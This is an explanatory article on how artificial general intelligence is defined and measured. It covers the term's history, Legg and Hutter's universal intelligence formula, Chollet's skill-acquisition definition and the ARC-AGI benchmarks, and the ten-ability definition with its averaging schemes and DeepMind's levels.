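# Artificial general intelligence: definitions, long-term planning, and whether machines that can replace human labour are near

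## Where the term came from and the words needed to discuss it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as broadly capable as a person. The term distinguishes such a system from the single-purpose programs, such as chess programs and speech recognisers, that make up much of the history of AI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies say they aim to build AGI. There is no generally accepted test for it, and people who use the term disagree about what it covers.

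They also disagree about whether it already exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put it two to three years away (Kanchwala 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, told an audience in Paris on 16 September that language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy 2026, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*).

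All three know the field well and can try the same public systems. They disagree partly about facts, but a good deal of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, the nonprofit that runs the field's annual conference, found no definition, test or threshold in Huang's statement. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties.

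### History of the term

The people who founded AI research in the 1950s wanted machines with the whole range of human intelligence, and they expected them soon. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 1970, Marvin Minsky predicted machines that could do things as varied as reading Shakespeare and greasing a car, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Neither forecast came true. Funding agencies lost patience in the 1970s, confidence collapsed again in the late 1980s, and by the 1990s most researchers were working on separate problems such as speech recognition, where they could show results. Ben Goertzel, who later popularized the term AGI, told the magazine that anyone who talked about real thinking machines then was considered "a nutcase".

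The earliest known use of the phrase comes from outside that community. In 1997 Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. Gubrud feared that fully automated military production would make any confrontation between equal powers unstable. In Gubrud's view, people limit the pace of war because they get tired, go home, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. Gubrud argued that automation had always lacked a general replacement for the human brain, and called that replacement artificial general intelligence. The definition covers AI systems that match or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise do the thinking. Gubrud did not require such systems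 to be conscious, resemble the brain, or have any ability their use does not call for.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose writers are mostly still at Google DeepMind, retells this history. It quotes the definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes the definition look more like a description of a mind than it was.

The term caught on through a book about ambitious AI that Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell and colleagues, Legg among them, date this to 2001, while Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* gives "2002 or so". The obvious alternative was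 "strong AI", but that implied calling other programs "weak AI", which seemed rude to the builders of one as good at chess as IBM's Deep Blue. The philosopher John Searle had also given "strong AI" a technical meaning, to do with whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. Goertzel was never wholly happy with the new name either, objecting in particular that no real intelligence is totally general.

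The resulting book described AGI systems as having some understanding of and control over themselves, and as able to solve varied problems in varied settings and learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. Goertzel and Pennachin focused on what the machine could learn, whereas Gubrud had focused on what it could replace. Current definitions still differ in much the same way.

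A small research community grew up around the name, with a workshop in 2006, an annual conference from 2008 and a journal from 2009. Members and outsiders disagreed about what the name implied. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that it came from frustration with a field that had narrowed to single tasks such as games, and was an attempt to return to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard it as a put-down of everyone else. Bryson has a point, since some of the "narrow" work, including work on games, later contributed to more capable general systems.

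The large laboratories then took up the term. OpenAI defined it in its charter in terms of paid work, and in 2023 Microsoft researchers said the language model GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. The term's meaning narrowed as it spread. One older proposal, the coffee test, required a machine to enter a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee. But robots still struggled with doorknobs and laundry long after computers had mastered difficult calculation, and Mitchell notes that common definitions gradually dropped physical abilities. AGI came to mean mastery of mental tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

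### Breadth and level

A narrow system handles one kind of problem, while a general system handles an open-ended range of them, including some that its makers did not train it for. A system's breadth is separate from its level of performance. A pocket calculator has almost no breadth, but it is far better than any person at arithmetic. The first large language models could attempt almost any task that people put into words, but they did most of them badly.

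Language models got their breadth from the way they learned. A model that predicts the next word in every sort of text must learn grammar and a good deal about the world the texts describe. Judging by this breadth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. Anyone who also expected the skill of a competent adult would have disagreed.

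In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems on both generality and performance. They classed systems as narrow or general and ranked each on a performance scale running from "No AI" through "Emerging" to "Superhuman". Under this scheme, the chatbots of the day counted as emerging AGI, meaning they were roughly equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The scheme makes claims easier to compare, but it did not specify which tasks to use or how many a system must handle to count as general. Average scores can also mislead, because AI systems tend to have a jagged profile, performing very well at some tasks and poorly at others that people find no harder.

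Superintelligence, the far end of both scales, is an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. Goertzel and other early advocates expected AGI to lead to it because human ability is, as Goertzel told Musser, "an arbitrary point". Gubrud went further in 1997, arguing that merely reproducing human intelligence in a machine would probably mean surpassing it. Such a machine would not tire, would have direct access to calculators and databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. That argument is plausible, and it may be one reason the two terms are often confused. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or when they are wondering whether a machine is conscious.

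### Model, agent and harness

In everyday talk, "an AI" can mean several things. A model is a trained network that takes in text or images and produces an output. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, checking results as it goes. A harness is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

The harness runs the model in a loop. It sends the model the goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model replies with a request to use one of them. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the record back, and the cycle repeats until the model replies that the work is finished. On long tasks the record can outgrow what the model can take in at once, so a good harness also selects what to keep.

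Such choices can greatly change a result. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests how efficiently AI systems pick up new skills, ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. The same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, according to the AGI Society.

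Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, because companies often do not disclose how their systems work inside, the parts may be hard to separate, and a model's score without its tools is a poor predictor of what the product will do. They concede that a model then seems to grow more intelligent when somebody writes better software around it, as if a person became cleverer on being handed a calculator. Their recommendation seems right for predicting what a system will do in use, but it is less helpful for finding out whether the model itself can learn or reason as people do.

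It also matters which system a claim is about. Within days of the September statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then converted it into a form a computer can check. On 10 September the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. The AGI Society sensibly concludes that when abilities are spread over several systems, no single system should be credited with all of them.

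### Tasks and jobs

A task is one piece of work with a result, such as translating a contract or finding the fault that crashes a program. A job is a changing set of tasks, together with responsibility for them. Whoever holds the job has to notice what needs doing, decide what can wait, deal with clients who change their minds, and answer for mistakes. A system might complete every task on a translator's list and still not do the translator's job, if a person has to write the list and catch the errors.

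When people say that AI can do human work, they may mean that it substitutes for a person, doing the work in their place, or that it makes the person more productive. Often it does only the latter. Astra, for example, made Goertzel more productive without replacing him. He told Musser that it did nothing he could not have done alone, but did it faster.

Most of the evidence concerns tasks, because testers can mark them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests a computer can score as pass or fail favour clear-cut problems and leave out the mess of real work. It is hard to deny that such tests overstate how well AI would do that work, though the size of the error is disputed. Gubrud's 1997 examples included organising and running a mine or a factory, which can't be scored quickly.

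### The AI effect and the lowered bar

Researchers have long complained of an "AI effect", in which people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Chess is the usual example. Critics attributed Deep Blue's 1997 win over the world champion Garry Kasparov to brute-force calculation. Reading printed text and recognising speech were also once central problems of AI, but came to be seen as ordinary engineering. Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, may be a more recent case. When Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of it in 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations, but the argument about AGI continued much as before.

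The complaint is only partly fair. Many people once thought a machine would need something like general intelligence to play chess at the highest level. Deep Blue played at that level and could do nothing else, so it was reasonable to stop using chess as a test of general intelligence. The complaint is fairer when a critic discards one test after another, as increasingly broad systems pass them, and never names a test that would be enough.

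The opposite charge is that companies lower the standard until their products meet it. Musser thinks the leading laboratories now try to erase a distinction between machine and human that the field used to defend. They have a financial motive. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* points out that Huang's announcement also called for bringing 400,000 Nvidia chips online, and that he had recently dismissed the term as meaningless. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, described the announcement as an attempt to take over "a scientific question by corporate fiat", in remarks quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). A commercial motive does not make the claim false, but it is a reason to write down the criterion before the results come in, which would restrain the sceptics as well.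 Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have done this by listing ten varied tasks, of which a system must complete eight to give strong evidence of generality.

Whether AGI has arrived therefore depends on what a system must do to count as AGI and how close the systems of late 2026 are to doing it. People who think it must learn as humans do and people who think it must do work that people are paid for can agree on every test result for the same machine and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

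## AGI as the ability to learn new things

Goertzel and Pennachin wanted a machine that could learn to solve problems its builders had not anticipated. Definitions in this tradition base general intelligence more on learning than on what a system already knows. Two of them are precise enough to examine in detail: a formula from 2007, and a 2019 account of skill and learning on which its creator based a well-known series of tests.

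### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the definitions of human intelligence that psychologists had proposed. Many of these describe an individual who succeeds, by some standard, in surroundings they do not fully know. Legg and Hutter condensed them into a single definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expressed each part of it mathematically.

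In their framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed and the player guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a player who notices this after a few rounds and changes the guess will earn more. The agent needs no instructions because it can learn the goal from the rewards, much as a dog learns from treats which trick its owner wants.

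An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

π is the agent and μ is a single environment. E is the set of all computable environments, meaning those whose behaviour, including any element of chance, a computer program can describe. Legg and Hutter also require that the total reward in each environment never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward, meaning the average it would collect over many fresh starts in the same environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has a high K because no program much shorter than the string can reproduce it.

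The term 2^(−K) is the weight given to each environment. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment with a K of 2 counts 64 times as much as one with a K of 8. The weights have to be uneven because there are infinitely many environments, and no one can average over them equally. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter likewise want their measure to favour agents that expect simple patterns.

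Nobody can compute the score exactly. Finding K requires knowing that no shorter program describes the same environment. That means checking what every shorter program does, but some never stop running, and no general method can identify which ones. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback of their measure, but they argue that a definition can be right even if tests only approximate it. They suggested generating random programs, using each as an environment for the agent, and weighting the results by the programs' lengths. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on building such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

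### A toy calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that there are only three environments, with K values of 2, 4 and 8. Agent A does very well in the simplest environment and poorly in the second, and earns nothing in the third. Agent B earns half the available reward in each.

| Environment | K | Weight | A's reward | A's contribution | B's reward | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
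| 1 | 2 | 0.2500 | 0.9 | 0.2250 | 0.5 | 0.1250 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 0.5 | 0.0313 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0039 | 0.0 | 0.0000 | 0.5 | 0.0020 |
| Score | | | | about 0.24 | | about 0.16 |

A scores higher, although it is the narrower agent, because the simplest environment carries 79% of the total weight. B could not catch up even with a perfect reward of 1 in both of the more complex environments, which would bring its score to only about 0.19. Equal weights would reverse the order, since B's average reward is 0.5 and A's is about 0.37.

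This is a strange result for a measure of general intelligence. It arises because the formula gives more weight to success in simpler environments and does not reward breadth for its own sake. A narrow agent loses heavily only if its speciality is complex. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer. Chess takes many bits to describe, so Deep Blue's success at it adds very little to its score, and the machine would miss even trivial patterns in other environments. They rank it below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. Agent A avoids such a low ranking because its speciality is the simplest of the three environments.

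The weights are a reasonable account of what an agent should expect before it has seen any evidence, but they are much harder to defend as a measure of which abilities matter. People value competence in complicated settings such as surgery or contract law, each of which would carry almost no weight. Critics of *Universal Intelligence* also dispute that the weights are reasonable expectations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which is about making decisions with missing data, supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

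### The dependence on a description language

A more technical objection is that K depends on the language in which the tester writes the descriptions. An environment that takes two bits to describe in one language might take eight in another. Suppose a second language swaps the K values of the first and third environments in the toy case. B's score stays at about 0.16 while A's falls to about 0.02, so B now wins easily even though neither agent's behaviour has changed.

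Changing the language changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That hardly matters when K measures the complexity of a very long string, but it can matter a great deal when K sets a weight, because a ten-bit difference changes the weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the language was simple, but they conceded that nobody had found an elegant way to choose the right language.

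Jan Leike and Hutter later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), that the problem was worse than this. A suitable choice of language can bring the score of any computable agent as close to the maximum as one likes. Another choice can bring AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter designed to be optimal, close to the minimum. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain routine, but gives no more reward once the agent departs from it. If the language makes this environment very easy to describe, an agent that follows the routine gets a high score, whatever the routine is. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

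Excluding such languages as contrived would require a definition of a "natural" language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, considers several, such as requiring that a short program can translate the language into some reference language. The tester then has to choose the reference language, which raises the same problem. Doing well in many unfamiliar environments still seems a good description of general intelligence, but the formula does not determine which environments count, so anyone who builds a real test has to decide that by judgement.

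### Chollet's definition

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing resources out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would think the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. Their measure favours agents that learn quickly from what they observe, but learning speed is only one influence on the total reward.

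In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how different the new tasks are from what it has met before. Suppose two people become equally good at a card game after an evening's play, but one had played similar games for years and the other had never held a card. On this definition, the second showed more intelligence because they learned more efficiently.

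Chollet's main argument is that skill by itself is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in prior knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice. For example, an engineer might work out how to solve a type of IQ question and write the solution as a program. The program will answer the questions correctly, but the intelligence was the engineer's. As an example of the second method, Chollet describes a simple lookup table that responds to each new situation by copying the best action from the most similar situation it has stored. With unlimited practice data, the table could master any video game but would still be useless at anything else.

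Chollet's example from real research is OpenAI Five, a system that played the computer game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Chollet concluded from cases like this that a test of intelligence must use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and must control for what the system knew and how much practice it had.

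Chollet also doubts that any measure can be universal. The No Free Lunch theorem implies that, averaged equally over every possible problem, no problem-solving method beats any other. People are good at the problems they meet, which are a small part of all possible problems. Chollet therefore takes human abilities as the reference point. This makes his measure narrower than Legg and Hutter's, but testers can apply it.

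The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether a concept as broad as intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill, though it grants that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. An adult who no longer learns quickly but uses decades of knowledge well would ordinarily count as intelligent. Legg and Hutter raise a similar puzzle about a young child, who learns faster than an adult but makes mistakes an adult would avoid.

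### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests put the definition into practice. Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles is of limited help, and having only a few examples restricts practice. Solving the puzzles requires only basic notions such as objects and counting.

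People found the puzzles easy. Two people who attempted the private set scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual competition. AI systems stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). At the end of that year, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, which Chollet called a genuine breakthrough. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence: OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI* (2025) responded by questioning how well ARC-AGI measures intelligence and proposing a different test.

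ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used harder puzzles whose rules combine several steps. At least two untrained members of the public solved each one. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. In 2026 four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the competition's main prize. A team from an Austrian non-profit came first with 91.25%, using open-source AI without internet access, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

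The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small turn-based games that come with no rules or stated goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper, describes the change as a shift from inferring rules to acting on them. A player has to explore to get information, form a model of how the game works, decide what the goal might be and plan a route to it. In one respect this brings the test closer to Legg and Hutter's framework, where the agent also has to discover its goal through interaction. They warned that such a setup makes it hard to tell whether an agent failed at the task or failed to work out what the task was, but ARC-AGI-3 deliberately tests the two abilities together.

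Scoring also changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that, for each level, the testers divide the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed and square the result, with a maximum of 1. An AI that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1%. This penalises systems that try everything until something works. At launch, the human action count came from the second-best of ten first-time players. People solved all 135 games, while the best AI model at the time scored 0.37%.

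### GPT-6 Astra's results

Scores rose quickly. In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter that preserves its reasoning.

With the standard harness, Astra loses its reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes it has chosen to write down. The adapter keeps the reasoning and condenses the older part of the record when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes results for six levels of reasoning effort, which suggest that memory was the main obstacle. Across the effort settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness but never fell below 96.7% with the adapter, even at "none".

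The adapter could be a form of cheating, since under Chollet's theory a clever harness may contain its designer's intelligence. Researchers from ARC Prize and Duke University had found a clear case of this with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. With a hand-built harness, it scored 97.1% on a game the builder knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The adapter seems different, because it contains no knowledge of the games. OpenAI had complained in July that the official setup put its models at a disadvantage. Its *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing old material, as OpenAI's own products already did, tripled an earlier model's score on the public games. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, replied that harnesses designed for the benchmark are off limits, but general settings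 available to every customer are fair. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The standard harness is better for comparing companies on equal terms, but the adapter probably gives a fairer comparison with people, who do not forget their reasoning after every move.

Astra also learned the games in few steps. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median is drawn from about 500 members of the public and covers only those who completed the level. This standard is easier to beat than the second-best of ten players, but still meaningful. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledges that this did not happen. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

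GPT-6.2 Astra has since beaten both of GPT-6 Astra's scores, and Claude Fable 5.2 has beaten its standard-harness score. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's results page with scores from the organisation's December announcement, as reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Date of release or test | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
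| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Not all capable models do well on the third version of the test. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the first version and 81.7% on the second, but only 2.55% on the third. The harness may explain part of that drop, but the drop still suggests that solving static puzzles and learning through exploration are fairly separate abilities.

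### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a very high score would not prove that a system met this definition, and it repeated the warning after Astra's result. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a definite end. Much of what people learn to do has none of these features. A person learning to manage a shop, for example, deals with customers who react differently to the same words, and the work has no definite end.

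ARC Prize is developing a fourth version of its benchmark for early 2027, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas. The organisation said in advance that it was measuring a gap that would move as AI improved, so it seems unfair to accuse it of discarding a test once machines pass it, as critics might. The approach is good for identifying what current systems lack, but much less useful for deciding when AGI has arrived, because passing one version leads only to the next.

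It is also hard to decide what counts as experience. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player takes in the game, but not the text and code a model absorbed in training or the reasoning it does between moves. Chollet's definition requires testers to allow for prior knowledge, which they cannot easily do for a model that has read a large part of the internet. People also bring prior knowledge, from childhood and from evolution, and nobody knows how to measure the two on one scale. Astra's result is therefore stronger evidence of how efficiently it learns a new game, given what it already knows, than of how efficiently it acquired that knowledge.

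ARC-AGI-3 also tests learning only over short periods. ARC Prize's human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or roughly ten minutes each. Learning a job takes months, often with little feedback, and ARC-AGI-3 does not test that.

Even with these limits, the definition takes account of a weakness that other tests tend to miss. A system with many skills may fail as soon as it meets a situation outside its training, and early results on ARC-AGI-3 showed this in models that were already writing software and passing professional examinations. The same criticism is harder to make of the leading models of late 2026.

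Learning new things efficiently is different from being useful. Someone could learn a new board game in ten minutes and still be unable to prepare a company's accounts. A system that learned accounting very inefficiently, from millions of examples, might still prepare good accounts, and a client would not care how it had learned. As EconoTimes pointed out in October 2026, Astra's results on the games do not settle whether it meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns paid work.

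## AGI as a match for the human mind

People are the only known example of general intelligence, so one way to define AGI is to list what a human mind can do and check whether a machine can do it too. Chollet compared machines with people on how efficiently they learn. Other researchers compare them on the whole range of mental abilities, including some that few people would call intelligence, such as remembering the plot of a film seen last weekend.

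### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models. To make the definition testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. The theory rests on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together. It places a general factor at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give in person now follow it.

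Hendrycks and colleagues based ten broad abilities on the theory, made each worth 10 points out of 100, and divided those points among narrower skills. The last two columns show their scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | How the 10 points divide | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture: 2 each | Does making a sandwich take longer than baking bread? | 8 | 9 |
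| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus: 2 each | Solve a word problem about bags of pens | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, understanding what others believe 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
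| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, images and video 4, combinations 2 | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or detail 3 | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding invented facts 4 | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
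| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | Do "tref" and "gref" rhyme? | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten skills, such as reading, copying and reacting: 1 each | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | 27 | 57 |

Anyone can apply this marking scheme by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Answering the sample questions correctly is not enough to earn the points, since a company could train its model on them. A score of 100 represents mastery of all ten areas, which a college degree does not guarantee, so many graduates would presumably score lower.

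Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to favour breadth, and they accept that other weightings would be reasonable. Some of the weights within those abilities are surprising. For example, planning, which other definitions of AGI treat as central, is worth one point in a hundred, the same as keeping a musical beat.

GPT-5 gained most of its 30 extra points by getting better at reasoning, mathematics and processing sound and images. Neither model scored anything for storing long-term memories. Training fixes a model's internal values, and using the model does not change them. A model can refer back to earlier parts of a conversation, but it has no record of that conversation in the next one unless the software around it supplies one.

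Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, think only this gap needs a research breakthrough and expect ordinary engineering to close the others. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model that cannot store long-term memories can score at most 90, so one scoring above 95 would need at least half the points for memory storage. In a later note on the essay, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

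In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models have probably closed some of the gaps. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which involves working out an unstated rule from feedback on one's guesses. GPT-6 Astra needed much the same skill, in a harder form, to get its near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3. That benchmark does not test whether Astra could remember the games a month later.

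### What an average hides

Two systems could both score 90 with very different abilities. System A might earn 9 points out of 10 for every ability, while system B earns full marks for nine abilities and nothing for long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues use a case like B's to warn about their own total score, saying that such a system would suffer from a form of amnesia.

Suppose a small firm tries System A and System B separately as an accounts clerk. On Monday a supplier asks for its invoices in a different format, and the manager explains that one customer always pays late and should not get reminders. System A makes occasional mistakes, as most clerks do, but by Friday it has learned how the firm works. System B produces flawless invoices on Monday, but on Tuesday it uses the old format and sends the customer a reminder. The manager could write B new instructions every morning,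 but would then be doing part of the clerk's job, so only A could hold this job.

B might still be the better choice for work that comes in self-contained pieces, such as translating short documents. Its weakness is also easy to predict, so the firm can plan around it. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a system that is very good on average can still be hard to use productively if people cannot tell where it will fail.

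One remedy is to use a stricter average. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The s values are the scores for the n abilities. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and high scores fully offset low ones. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the nth root. At p = −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores more. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This reduces GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% is GPT-5's total in an early version of *A Definition of AGI*.

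For the two imaginary systems, the calculation gives:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90% | 90% |
| Geometric mean | 90% | 25% |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 90% | about 38% |

B's lower figures depend partly on an arbitrary choice. The geometric mean of any set of scores that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The figures for B assume a millionth of a full score. If the replacement were 1% of a full score, B's geometric mean would be 63% instead of 25%, although B would be the same system. The stricter average still shows that something is badly wrong, but the advice from Hendrycks and colleagues to report all ten scores alongside the total seems better, since an employer needs to know which ability is missing.

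### Levels of performance and autonomy

Google DeepMind's 2023 grading scheme avoids a single total. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate a system by the level it reaches on most tasks, so brilliance at a few does not raise its grade. They define the levels by comparison with people:

| Level | Name | Performance required |
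|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None |
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the comparison group, which from level 2 upwards consists of adults who have the relevant skill. A system's written English, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Each level has a narrow and a general version. "Competent AGI" requires level 2 on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think this level best fits most earlier definitions of AGI, whereas OpenAI's definition, which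 concerns paid work, is closer to level 4.

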